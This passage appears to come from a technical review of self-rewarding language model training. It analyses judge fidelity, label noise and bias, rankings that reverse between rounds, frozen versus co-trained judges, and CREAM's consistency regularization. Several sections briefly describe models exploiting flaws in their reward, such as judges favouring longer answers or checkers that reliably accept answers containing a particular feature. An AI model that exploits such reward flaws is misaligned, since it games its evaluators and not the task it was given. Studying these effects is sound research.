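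These baselines also lacked a safeguard from the 70B run, which used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both trained each pass for one full epoch. If a small model peaks halfway through a pass and then gets worse, the results on this fixed schedule include the decline, and the next pass uses the worse model as both writer and judge. This alone could explain some of the gap between the 70B model and the smaller ones.

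The Meta team applied the same length rule to its baseline as to its own method. The method's advantage would have looked larger against a loop whose answers grew longer every round. The baseline's ten-point gain is therefore hard to dismiss, because the team had a reason to want a lower number.

Zhu and colleagues had mixed incentives. Their main claim is that manipulated prompts can ruin a loop that otherwise works, so they needed the undisturbed runs to go well. They also propose a defence, which looks most useful where the undisturbed loop fails, as it did for Llama-3.2-3B. The other three models' safety gains fit the first incentive and Llama-3.2-3B's collapse fits the second, so the incentives add little credibility to either result.

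### Single runs

The main table doesn't show how much the scores vary across repeated runs. Training involves chance at several points, including the sampling of candidate answers and the order of the training pairs, so a run with a different random seed would give a different score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their comparisons use single runs and need more seeds.

Two side experiments give a rough idea of the variation between runs. In them, Wang and colleagues multiplied the DPO loss by 0.5 and 0.25, which they suggest acts much like lowering the learning rate. This is doubtful because their optimizer, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which nearly cancels a constant factor. The two runs and the main run are then close to repeats of one experiment. The three scored 80.99, 80.62 and 81.29 at M2, a spread of 0.67 points. The first-pass gain of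 0.75 points is about the same size, as is the chance error from the limited number of test questions. All three runs finished above M1's 80.24, so the gain may be real, but it is probably less than a point.

The other experiment varied the wording of the judging instructions for Llama-3.1-8B on the safety task. Zhu and colleagues trained the model with their original instructions, a paraphrase and a rearranged version, and the final scores were 92.2%, 92.4% and 92.5%. The gain of a little over two points thus seems fairly stable. The judge also seems fairly stable, at least for safe-or-unsafe verdicts, whereas changing the scoring prompt had a large effect on the 70B baseline's accuracy.

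Variation of this size is too small to explain losses of 9, 12 or 43 points, but both checks come from runs that remained stable. A model trained on its own labels could behave much less predictably near collapse, where a slightly worse first round might send one run into decline while another recovers. One run per model isn't enough to tell whether Llama-3.2-3B always collapses or only sometimes does.

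## Measurements of how the self-assigned rewards go wrong

Benchmark scores show whether a model got better or worse, but not which part of the training loop was responsible. Four research groups also recorded the rewards during training. They compared rankings from successive rounds, compared two kinds of reward, tracked answer lengths and scores, and measured how far apart the chosen and rejected answers were.

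### How a tie becomes a label

When all the answers to a prompt are equally good, their scores differ only by chance, but the loop still makes a pair from the highest and lowest. If the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of s, the top and bottom scores will be about 2.3s apart on average for five answers and about 2.7s apart for seven, so sampling more candidates widens the spurious gap. Averaging several gradings reduces s, but it also makes exact ties rarer, so the rule that discards tied prompts removes fewer of these prompts. Implicit rewards almost never tie, so they produce a pair for nearly every prompt.

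DPO then treats the label as certain. In the Bradley–Terry model, two equally good answers should have equal rewards, which gives each a 50% chance of winning. But the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards widens. At a gap of 3, the loss is 0.05 and the model gives 95% probability to a preference that was originally random. *CREAM* calls this overconfident labeling. Its example is a pair of answers that people rated highly but successive versions of one model ranked in opposite orders.

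Such ties seem to be common. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had each version of its 8B baseline pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two. M1 agreed with GPT-4 on 61.7% of these pairs if a tie counts as half an agreement, and on 73.5% if ties are left out. Both figures can hold only if about half the pairs were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had no stable preference even though M1 had a clear favorite among the seven answers.

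These labels affect both the answers and the grading in the next round. The model writes more answers like the chosen ones. Training on the labels also directly changes the scores of a judge that uses the implicit reward. The effect on a prompted judge is less direct, since DPO trains the model on answers and not on gradings, but its gradings can still shift because the same weights produce both.

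Inherited errors do the most damage when they are biased in the same direction. Given 1,000 pairs of equally good answers in which one is longer, random labels will favor the longer answer about 500 times, give or take 16, so their effects on length nearly cancel. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time will favor it in 200 more pairs than it favors the shorter one, which trains the model to write longer answers.

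Labels assigned at random are noise, which mostly wastes training. The preference for longer answers is reward bias, which trains the model toward behavior nobody intended. The literature often conflates the two. For example, *CREAM* uses the term "rewarding bias" for what it explains as largely noise from near-ties. A separate problem is loss of contrast, where the chosen and rejected answers become so similar that even a correct label teaches the model little.

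### Rankings that reverse between rounds

Wang and colleagues had successive versions of Llama-3 rank the same five answers to each prompt by implicit reward. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In the plain loop, τ was −0.22 between M1 and M2, meaning they put 39% of answer pairs in the same order, and −0.08 between M2 and M3, meaning 46%. The two models would have had the same chosen and rejected answers on 3% of prompts in the first comparison and 12% in the second, compared with 5% for random rankings.

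Wang and colleagues conclude that the labels contain noise, but noise alone could lower τ only to zero. Two judges that are each right more often than wrong, and make independent mistakes, agree on more than half of all pairs, so their τ is positive. A τ of −0.22 over thousands of prompts means that the rewards shifted systematically, because the later reward tends to be higher for responses that the earlier one ranked low.

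Some of that reversal may come from how Wang and colleagues measured it. M0 is the reference model, so its implicit reward is zero for every answer, and they rank answers by its raw log-probability instead. M1's reward is its own log-probability minus M0's. A higher M0 log-probability therefore raises an answer in M0's ranking and lowers it in M1's, which makes the two rankings differ more even if the labels are correct.

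This should affect only a comparison of M1 with M0, and the main table lists −0.22 as the comparison of M2 with M1. But an appendix gives the same 39% agreement for the first training step of the repaired method, for which the main table gives 73%. That step does compare M1 with M0, so the −0.22 may belong to it. The −0.08 is more trustworthy. Both rewards in that comparison subtract the same log-probability, which should make the rankings more alike, but they were still nearly unrelated.

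Wang and colleagues also measured how often the models picked the better of two answers, using self-generated pairs with known correct labels and RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with an agreed winner. No self-rewarding method exceeded about 70% accuracy, and the plain loop did worse than the repaired one. If the errors at 70% accuracy were purely random, a model could still improve by training on the labels, but more slowly, because the training signal would be about 40% as strong as with perfect labels (0.7 − 0.3).

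High consistency doesn't make a judge accurate. The repaired version reached a τ of 0.84 and still stayed within the 70% limit. Judges from two rounds would agree almost perfectly if both strongly preferred long answers, and a judge that had improved would disagree with its predecessor. The plain loop's low τ shows that its labels are unstable, but not whether the earlier or later ones are worse.

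### Two rewards in one model

Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's prompted judge and implicit reward disagreed on about half of newly generated pairs. On pairs from the previous round, which the model had already trained on, the two disagreed almost as often, at 50.0%, 48.6% and 48.3% in the three rounds.

Zhou and colleagues argue that training should have brought the implicit reward into line with the old labels. If it did, the current prompted judge contradicts the previous round's labels about half the time. But they compute the implicit reward against the base Mistral model, so it also reflects the supervised training before the loop and need not match the labels from any single round. Their appendix acknowledges that a different reference model can reverse the implicit reward's preference.

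A simpler explanation is that the prompted judge was close to guessing. When it gave the two responses in a RewardBench pair different scores, it favored the correct one about 50% of the time with Mistral-7B and 60% with Mistral-7B-Instruct. A judge that guesses will disagree with any other judge half the time, even a perfect one. The disagreement therefore suggests random noise in the prompted judge and is weak evidence about the implicit reward, which was more accurate on RewardBench. The training results fit this explanation. Over three passes with the implicit reward, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.7% to 14.2%, while with the prompted judge it rose to 12.6% and fell back to 10.7%.

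One result suggests that the rewards themselves got worse. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the RewardBench pairs where the two rewards agreed fell gradually from round to round. RewardBench is fixed, so its questions didn't get harder, but the subset on which the rewards agree changes, and a different mix of pairs could lower the accuracy even if neither reward had become worse.

The Meta baseline's judge showed no steady decline in agreement with GPT-4. The table gives this agreement, with ties counted as half, on answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The middle column covers 170 pairs in which GPT-4 found a clear winner, and the last column covers pairs made of the answers the judge itself rated best and worst.

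| Model | Pairs with a clear winner for GPT-4 | Judge's own best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 51.5% | 61.7% |
| M2 | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| M3 | 52.7% | 54.9% |
| M4 | 55.7% | 61.1% |
| M5 | 53.0% | 64.4% |

With 170 pairs, the sampling error is about four points, so the middle column shows no trend. The last column dips and then ends above its starting point. These figures bear on how accurate a judge needs to be, because this 8B model gained ten points on AlpacaEval even though its judge was barely better than chance on ordinary pairs. However, the loop trains on the highest- and lowest-scored of seven candidates, where M1 judged more accurately, and that may have been enough.

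### Longer answers and crowded scores

Length gives the clearest evidence of reward bias. Zhou and colleagues ran the plain loop with a prompted judge on Mistral-7B-Instruct and obtained these AlpacaEval 2.0 results:

| Model | Mean answer length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1,549 | 16.1% | 23.5% |
| M2 | 1,916 | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| M3 | 2,446 | 27.2% | 24.8% |
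| M4 | 2,871 | 28.4% | 24.0% |

Both win rates rose in the first pass, so the answers probably got somewhat better as they got longer. After that, the raw rate kept rising while the length-controlled rate fell. By M4 the answers were 85% longer and the raw win rate was up by 12.3 points, but the length-controlled rate was up by only half a point, well within chance error. The Mistral model's raw gain was as large as the 70B model's and nearly vanished after correcting for length, but this doesn't show that the 70B model's gain would also vanish.

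The Meta team attributes the growth to the judge's preference for longer answers. It trained M5 from the same M4 twice, once with its length rule and once without. Without the rule, the answers averaged 2,063 characters instead of 2,005, the raw win rate was 0.7 points higher, and the length-controlled win rate was 0.8 points lower. The Mistral run showed the same pattern, but these differences are too small to be strong evidence on their own.

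The team also found that the five-point scale often produced ties, and that scores moved closer to the maximum as training went on. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so this crowding is harmless if the judge still ranks the answers correctly. But when most candidates score between 4 and 5, their differences are small and more of the labels are due to chance, so bunched scores are a sign of random noise more than of bias.

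The team reports that the judge's mean score on a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 over two passes of its own method, which also trains the judge on comparisons between its gradings. Because the answers were fixed, the rise shows that the extra training made the judge more lenient. The figure may not apply to the plain loop, which has no such training and for which the team gives no comparable series. In the plain loop, scores could also bunch near the maximum because the answers are better.

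### Answers that grow alike

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the plain loop on Llama-3.1-8B for four passes and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers in each preference pair. The average gap between the two scores shrank ninefold, and the model's last-layer representations of the two answers became more similar.

The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the weights, shows why this matters:

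∇L = −β · σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The σ term, which is always between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the pair. The bracket sets the direction and equals the change that would make the chosen answer more likely minus the change that would make the rejected answer more likely. If the two changes are nearly the same, the bracket and the gradient are both close to zero.

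The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If two answers begin with the same words, those words contribute identical terms to both halves of the bracket, and the terms cancel. For example, if two 100-token answers share their first 90 tokens, the pair trains the model only on the last ten tokens of each.

Wang and colleagues extend the argument to answers that differ in wording but have similar internal representations, h_w and h_l. They derive the bound

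‖∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)‖ ≤ C · ‖h_w − h_l‖

where C is a finite number that depends on the pair. The reasoning is that a smooth function can't change much between two nearby points. But the proof treats text as continuous and assumes that the mapping from text to representation doesn't depend on the weights in training. Neither holds for a language model, so the bound works better as an intuition than as a theorem about real training runs. The appendix also argues that the difference in implicit reward, r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), goes to zero as the answers converge. But every DPO pass starts with that difference at zero, so it isn't a symptom of failure.

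A vanishing gradient would explain a plateau better than a decline, since a model that stops learning keeps the ability it has. The plain loop in this study didn't plateau. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 8.7% at M1 to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% over successive passes. The last pass still added 2.4 points, although its pairs had far less contrast than the first pass's. Loss of contrast may explain why gains shrink, but it can't by itself explain why Llama-3.2-3B lost 43 points on the safety task.

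Weak gradients could do harm indirectly, because they don't necessarily lead to small updates with an optimizer such as AdamW. If the useful part of the gradient shrinks and the random part doesn't, more of each update is noise.

The ninefold drop could mean that the answers converged, that the judge became worse at telling them apart, or both. If the judge picked winners at random, the average gap measured by GPT-4o-mini would be zero however much the answers differed. The rise in similarity supports convergence but doesn't rule out a worse judge.

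### Whether the errors build up

Wang and colleagues hypothesize in *CREAM* that small models stop improving because bias accumulates, with wrong labels in one round making the next round's labels worse. This is plausible, but the measurements have other explanations, because the answers and the judge change at the same time in a self-rewarding loop.

Labels can get worse from one round to the next, even if the judge stays the same and no errors carry over, because the answers it compares become closer in quality. Suppose each of the judge's scores has a random error with standard deviation s. If two answers differ in quality by s, the judge ranks them correctly 76% of the time. If the difference is one-ninth as large, it ranks them correctly only 53% of the time.

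In the Mistral-7B-Instruct run, answers grew 24%, 28% and 17% longer in successive rounds. Even a judge whose preference for length stayed constant would produce much the same pattern, because each round would start from the longer answers of the round before.

The other two measurements don't show a clear deterioration either. In *CREAM*, agreement between successive rankings in the plain loop rose from 39% to 46%. The disagreement between the two rewards in Mistral-7B was already at chance level in the first round, so it had little room to get worse.

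If every round's judge graded the same answers, it would be possible to tell whether the judge had become worse or the comparisons had become harder. The Meta team's figures come close to this test. But a decline on it wouldn't show that the judge's own earlier labels were the cause. Showing that requires a second training run with a frozen judge, in which the answers still change but errors can't feed back into the grading.

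## Experiments that change the judge and hold the rest fixed

If a weak judge holds small models back, a better one should fix a failing run even when the answering model, prompts and training settings stay the same. Researchers have tested this by replacing the judge and by changing a known share of its labels.

### Replacing the judge

In *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues reran the loop on Llama-2-7B, replacing the model's own judge with a stronger outside evaluator, which they called an oracle. They took scores from InternLM2, a model trained to rate answers, and made them more accurate using the correct answers to the benchmark questions. On the chat version of Llama-3-8B, they compared this oracle with the implicit reward and a prompted judge. The table gives mean accuracy over the five benchmarks.

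| Model | Judge | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | oracle | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | own implicit reward | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | oracle | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | own implicit reward | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | own prompted scores | 80.24 | 77.62 | 77.17 |

Llama-2-7B gained 10.0 points with the oracle as judge, but lost 9.3 when it judged its own answers. The model wrote its own candidate answers in both runs, so a 7B model's answers evidently include enough good ones to learn from if the judge sorts them correctly. The gain was largest on OpenBookQA, at 14.0 points, the same amount the self-judged run lost there.

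Wang and colleagues describe the oracle run as an upper bound because its judge has the benchmark answers. Most of the training prompts come from these benchmarks, so the judge can usually identify the correct candidates without solving the problem, and no judge that has to solve it can do better. The answer key probably also favors answers in the exact form that the tests require. It is unknown how much Llama-2-7B would have gained from InternLM2's scores alone. The comparison also can't locate a threshold in judge quality, because it includes only a poor judge and a nearly perfect one.

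Llama-3-8B gained only 1.9 points from the oracle over two passes. Even with this very good judge, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.0% in the second pass, below where it started. One possible cause is that InternLM2's preferences may have decided many of the pairs, because an answer key can't rank five candidates that are all correct. That must happen often with a model that solves nearly four in five of these problems.

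The prompted judge did worse than the implicit reward. Llama-3-8B lost 2.6 points in the first pass and another 0.5 in the second, with losses on every benchmark except GSM8K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to 7B-level models' limited ability to grade from written instructions. But they mention no judging examples in their seed data. Such examples made the 70B judge much more accurate, so an 8B model trained on them might have graded better.

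Using an outside judge doesn't always improve results. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge throughout the loop with AutoJ, a separate judge model available with 6 or 13 billion parameters. The smaller version gave results comparable to self-judging. They concluded that self-judging "may lack advantages" against a stronger reward model. This fits the idea that a judge's accuracy matters more than whether the judge and the writer are the same model.

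### Self-reward fidelity

Finding a threshold requires varying the judge's reliability in steps. Zhu and colleagues did this on their safety task, in which the model marks each of its own answers as safe or unsafe. They measure reliability by self-reward fidelity (SRF), the average agreement between the model's own rewards and a trusted evaluator's:

SRF = E[1 − |o(x, y) − s(x, y)|]

Here x is a prompt, y is the current model's answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. GPT-5 gives the answer a score of o(x, y) and the model gives it s(x, y), both between 0 and 1. A safe-or-unsafe verdict is either 1 or 0, so on this task fidelity is the share of answers on which the model and GPT-5 agree. It started at 84.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and 71.8% for Llama-3.2-3B.

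Measuring fidelity takes few outside labels. For a trained Llama-3.1-8B, fidelity estimates from 256 labeled answers had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so other studies of small models could have reported fidelity with little effort.

A judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9%, higher than the model's 84.8%, because GPT-5 rated 89.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's initial answers as safe. Such a judge would have produced no preference pairs. The two figures also imply that at most 40% of the answers the model marked unsafe were really unsafe. If the model caught all of the 10.1% of answers that were unsafe, then its errors, 15.2% of all answers, were all safe answers marked unsafe, and the share was 10.1 out of 25.3. If it missed some, the share was lower. The loop improved anyway, probably because an answer marked unsafe was still more likely to be unsafe than one marked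 safe.

### Flipping the labels

Zhu and colleagues then altered the model's labels while keeping the starting model and training recipe the same. To lower fidelity, they flipped labels that agreed with GPT-5, each with probability ε, which reduces fidelity from F to F(1 − ε). To raise it, they did the same to labels that disagreed, which increases fidelity to F + ε(1 − F). For example, flipping 15% of the Llama-3.1-8B labels that agreed with GPT-5 lowers fidelity from 84.8% to 72.1%.

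Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.3 points in three rounds when its labels were unchanged. The gain shrank to 0.3 points at a starting fidelity of 80.6%. The model lost 6.1 points at 76.3% fidelity and 13.3 points at 72.1%.

In a more extreme test, they flipped 80% of the correct labels, and only 11.6% of answers were safe after three rounds. This result is less informative than it looks because fidelity was then 17.0%. The judge disagreed with GPT-5 about five times out of six, so its labels were mostly reversed rather than unreliable, and DPO trained the model toward unsafe answers.

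Correcting labels had the opposite effect and raised Llama-3.1-8B to 95.6%. But the corrected labels came from GPT-5, so this is partly training on a stronger model's judgments, much like the oracle run in *CREAM*.

Llama-3.2-3B got worse when its labels were left unchanged. Zhu and colleagues then corrected 10% and 20% of its wrong labels, which raised its starting fidelity to 74.6% and 77.4%, respectively. Fidelity could then improve at first, but answer quality didn't improve and sometimes fell with further rounds. When they corrected at least 30% of the wrong labels, which raised fidelity to about 80% or more, both answer quality and fidelity improved for one or two rounds before leveling off. The 3B model can therefore learn from its own answers, and its poor grading is a large part of why the plain loop failed.

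Zhu and colleagues conclude that the threshold depends on the model, since the two models changed from gain to loss at different levels of flipping. But they changed at similar levels of fidelity. Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly at 80.6% fidelity and lost at 76.3%, while Llama-3.2-3B gained at about 80% but not at 77.4%. A single break-even point around or slightly below 80% would fit both. The models differ mainly in their starting fidelity, which was above that point for one and well below it for the other.

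It would be a mistake to apply the 80% figure to other tasks, because what a given fidelity means depends on how many of the answers are good. Qwen3-4B made its small gain on ARC-Challenge from a starting fidelity of 78.5%. It answered only 32.2% of those questions correctly, so a judge that rejected every answer would have had a fidelity of 67.8%, well below Qwen3-4B's. On the safety task, a fidelity of 84.8% was lower than a judge that always gave the same verdict would have achieved.

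### Freezing the judge

Bad labels can harm any model trained on them, whatever their source. To measure how much the self-rewarding loop adds to the damage, Zhu and colleagues ran pairs of training runs on Llama-3.1-8B. Both runs in a pair made the same first update, from the same prompts, answers and partly flipped labels. The researchers flipped no labels after that update. In one run, the current model kept judging its own answers. In the other, a frozen copy of the starting model did the judging, while the answering model continued to train and write new answers.

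The table gives changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points. The first-update column is the total change minus the later change.

| Starting fidelity | Correct labels flipped | First update | Next two rounds, co-trained judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 5% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | 10% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | 15% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
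| 67.8% | 20% | – | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | 80% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the flipped labels themselves accounted for about half a point of the loss. Nearly all of the rest came in the next two rounds, after the flipping had stopped, and only when the judge had trained along with the writer. At 76.3%, answer quality rose in the first update and then fell by 7.2 points. This is the best available evidence that errors build up in a self-rewarding loop. Harder comparisons can't explain the loss, because the judge in the frozen run also compares new answers, and that run hardly declines.

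The control also changes what the threshold means. The frozen judge was the original one, so its fidelity was 84.8%, not 72.1%, and only the first round's labels were worse. The experiment therefore shows that one bad round can ruin a co-trained judge and that going back to the original judge prevents this. It doesn't test how a model would fare under a judge that stayed at 72% throughout.

These appear to be single runs, and the later losses don't rise steadily as fidelity falls. The co-trained model lost 12.8 points at 72.1% fidelity but only 9.2 at 67.8%. Run-to-run variation of a few points could explain that difference, but not the gap between 12.8 and 0.1.

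When the labels are good, freezing the judge slightly lowers the rate of safe answers. With no labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B gave 91.5% safe answers with a frozen judge and 92.2% with a co-trained one. The frozen judge's fidelity stayed at 84.8%, while the co-trained judge's rose to 91.1%. Co-training thus seems to amplify whatever the labels contain, good or bad.

*J-Zero* (2026) is a counterexample to the claim that co-training always degrades a judge. Its judge, which adapts alongside the model it grades, improved from 92.61% to 93.95% on RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, and from 85.08% to 89.85% on the hardest pairs. Unlike the judge in plain self-rewarding, which changes only as a side effect of training on answers, this judge is trained to stay suited to the latest model's answers. It was also very accurate to begin with, so the result doesn't rule out that co-training degrades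 a poor judge.

### Why training the writer can damage the judge

Zhu and colleagues offer a short mathematical argument for how the damage spreads. The writer and the judge share all their weights, θ, so an update meant for one also moves the other. Let g_A be the gradient of the DPO loss on pairs of answers. Let L_J be a DPO loss on verdicts, in which the verdict that agrees with GPT-5 is the chosen one and the opposite verdict is the rejected one, and let g_J be its gradient. A low L_J means that the model tends to judge as GPT-5 does. One training step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_A, and for a small step the judging loss changes by about

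−η ⟨g_J, g_A⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case a step that improves the answers improves the judge too. This could explain why fidelity rose along with answer quality in the successful runs.

Wrong labels change g_A. Suppose they change it so much that the inner product falls to −γ or below, for some positive γ. The judging loss then rises by at least

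ηγ − (K/2) η² ‖g_A‖²

where K limits how fast g_J can change as the weights move. The expression is positive whenever η is smaller than 2γ/(K‖g_A‖²), so any sufficiently small step makes the judge worse. The worse judge then supplies the next round's labels.

The argument is correct as far as it goes, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume its most important step, which is that low fidelity makes the inner product negative. Labels can be wrong half the time and leave a gradient that is weak but harmless. The argument also covers only a single step of plain gradient descent on a fixed batch of answers, while the experiments used many steps of Adam and the answers changed between rounds. In addition, L_J is only a proxy for fidelity. A proof of collapse would have to show how a drop in fidelity in one round affects the gradient in the next, and follow that effect over several rounds.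 Zhu and colleagues leave this to future work.

They measured the directions of the gradients. The answer gradient from correct labels mostly agreed with the judging gradient, but the two pointed in opposing directions in runs where they deliberately manipulated the training prompts to mislead the judge. They report no such measurement for the runs with flipped labels, so the mechanism in those runs is a plausible inference from the frozen-judge results.

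### From flipped labels to real judges

In these experiments, GPT-5 determines which labels count as correct, and therefore which ones to flip, and it also scores the final answers. If GPT-5 makes systematic errors about safety, a model that learned them would appear to improve. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Qwen3Guard, a much smaller safety classifier, and found that switching the evaluator changed final answer quality by at most 1.0 points and fidelity by at most 1.4. But they made this comparison for only one model on one task, in a run that had already collapsed to about 50% safe answers, and two evaluators can easily agree that a collapsed model is bad while disagreeing about finer differences.

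A greater difficulty is that the flips were random, unlike a real judge's mistakes. They were lopsided, with at least 88% changing "safe" to "unsafe", because most of Llama-3.1-8B's correct labels were "safe". But they were unrelated to an answer's length, tone or wording, so the model had no feature to exploit, whereas with a self-judge that favors long answers it could exploit length.

Research on a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives some idea of how much this matters. In this method, an outside checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the model trains on the marks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty checkers, describes a prediction that when a fraction p of the marks flips at random, the speed of learning is proportional to J = 1 − 2p. The model should keep learning, more slowly, as long as J is positive. Results for Qwen2.5-7B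 fit this prediction. With the marks flipped on 40% of questions, it still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean marks. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still positive at 0.4.

The threshold of about 80% also comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Both models in the flipping experiment belong to the Llama family, so the threshold may partly reflect an unusual sensitivity of Llama models to wrong labels. A Qwen model might tolerate considerably more wrong labels, but nobody seems to have run the flipping experiment on one.

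Systematic errors have a different effect, which depends on how consistently they occur. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with checkers that wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature. When an error rule triggered by "python" applied every time, training collapsed. When it applied 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on whether the model can find an error that is reliably rewarded. A self-judge with 90% fidelity could be more dangerous than one with 75% if its mistakes all favor the same kind of answer.

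The size of the judge is also a poor predictor of how good the trained model will be, at least when the judge has marking schemes to follow. In *EvoLM* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model wrote marking schemes, and a frozen Qwen3 judge used them to grade the model's answers. Larger judges graded more accurately, with scores on JudgeBench, a test for judges, rising from 34.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 62.3% at 14 billion. But the judge with 1.7 billion parameters produced the best answering model, which averaged 69.3% across its tests. Larger judges produced models that averaged between 66.5% and 69.0%, and the smallest judge produced one that averaged 67.9%. These differences are small, and all the judges used marking schemes from an 8B model. *EvoLM* attributes the result to the content of the marking schemes, which is plausible given how much the choice of scoring prompt mattered at 70B.

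These numbers don't show whether the original 70B run was above the threshold. Its M1 agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of answer pairs, but this can't be compared with the break-even fidelity of about 80%, because fidelity compares scores on single answers. The 70B judge gave scores out of five. Suppose the right scores for three answers are 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives all of them a 4. After dividing by five, its average error is 0.13, for a fidelity of 87%, but its scores don't show which answer is best. A judge that scored every answer two points too low would have a fidelity of only 60% but would rank the answers perfectly.

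Meta's Llama-3-8B baseline improved despite its weak judge, which is another reason not to apply the safety threshold to general helpfulness. Three rounds may also be too few to call a fidelity of 84.8% sufficient, since the Llama-3-8B in *CREAM* held up for two rounds and then got worse in each of the next three. The missing experiment is to flip a growing share of the preference labels in a 70B run and see whether its gains disappear at the same pair accuracy as an 8B model's. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a model of that size.

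## Consistency regularization

A better judge fixed the self-rewarding loop on Llama-2-7B, but a model that grades its own answers doesn't have one. CREAM (Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model), by Wang and colleagues, uses the model's previous version instead. The current and previous models rank the same answers, and the less their rankings agree, the less strongly the current model trains on its own labels.

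### From two rankings to a loss

CREAM starts like the plain loop with the implicit reward. The current model ranks its five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst form the training pair. The previous model (M0 in the first pass) then ranks the same five answers.

CREAM compares the two rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order (concordant pairs) minus the share that they put in opposite orders (discordant pairs). It rescales τ to a consistency rate between 0 and 1:

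C = (τ + 1)/2

Without ties, C is simply the share of concordant pairs. CREAM averages it over all the prompts in the round, and the model then trains on

L = C · L_DPO(chosen, rejected) + (1 − C) · L_DPO(rejected, chosen)

The second term is the ordinary DPO loss with the labels swapped. If C is 1, this term disappears and CREAM is the same as the plain self-rewarding loop. If C is 0.5, the two terms cancel at the start of training, and the model learns no preference.

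Suppose the current model ranks five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the previous model ranks the same answers 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The two rankings reverse the order of the first two answers and of the last two, so 2 of the 10 pairs are discordant, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and C is 0.8. The training pair is the first answer against the fifth. Both models rank the first higher, so C is below 1 only because the rankings differ on other pairs.

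### Why this is label smoothing

Write Δ for the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and P = σ(Δ) for the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer being better. Swapping the labels changes Δ to −Δ, and σ(−Δ) = 1 − P, so the loss for one pair is

L = −C log P − (1 − C) log(1 − P)

This is the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction, except that the target is C instead of 1. Machine-learning researchers call this label smoothing. The slope of the loss is

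dL/dΔ = P − C

Training widens the gap while P is below C and narrows it once P is above C. The loss is smallest at P = C, where the gap is Δ = log(C/(1 − C)). When C = 0.8, the smoothed loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at a gap of 1.39 and rises to 0.65 at a gap of 3. The plain DPO loss has slope P − 1, which is negative at every gap, so it keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum at any finite gap.

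Smoothing limits how confident the model becomes in a wrong label, but it doesn't correct the label. If the rejected answer is the better one, a C of 0.8 still trains the model toward 80% confidence in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues derive the loss from a penalty on confidence. To the DPO loss they add λ(−log P − log(1 − P)), which is smallest when the model has no preference between the two answers. Collecting terms and dividing by 1 + 2λ gives the smoothed loss with

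C = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ)

They then set λ to the share of discordant pairs and use the approximation C ≈ 1 − λ, which equals (τ + 1)/2.

The approximation is good only when λ is small. In the example λ is 0.2, and the exact formula gives 0.86 instead of 0.8. For two unrelated rankings λ is 0.5, and the exact formula gives 0.75 instead of 0.5. For completely reversed rankings it gives 0.67 instead of 0. The exact values stay above 0.5, as expected, since a penalty on confidence should weaken a preference without reversing it. But CREAM's C can fall below 0.5, and the model is then trained to prefer the answer it ranked last. Wang and colleagues say they reverse the order when there is evidence that the labels are backwards. That may be reasonable, but it is an assumption that doesn't follow from the penalty.

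### Results on Llama models

On the chat version of Llama-3-8B, CREAM raised mean accuracy over the five benchmarks from 80.24% at M1 to 83.37% at M3. All five benchmarks rose over that period, and the mean gain of about three points is well above chance error. Accuracy peaked at 83.65% at M4 and was still 82.73% at M6, when the plain loop had fallen to 68.59%.

CREAM must have reused training prompts just as the plain loop did, yet it lost only 0.92 points between M4 and M6. Reused prompts alone therefore don't cause a late collapse like the plain loop's, though they may make bad labels more harmful.

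At M3, CREAM scored 1.25 points higher than the run with the oracle judge. GSM8K accounts for 1.14 of those points, because the oracle run's score on that benchmark fell in its second pass. The two runs' combined scores on the other four benchmarks are about equal.

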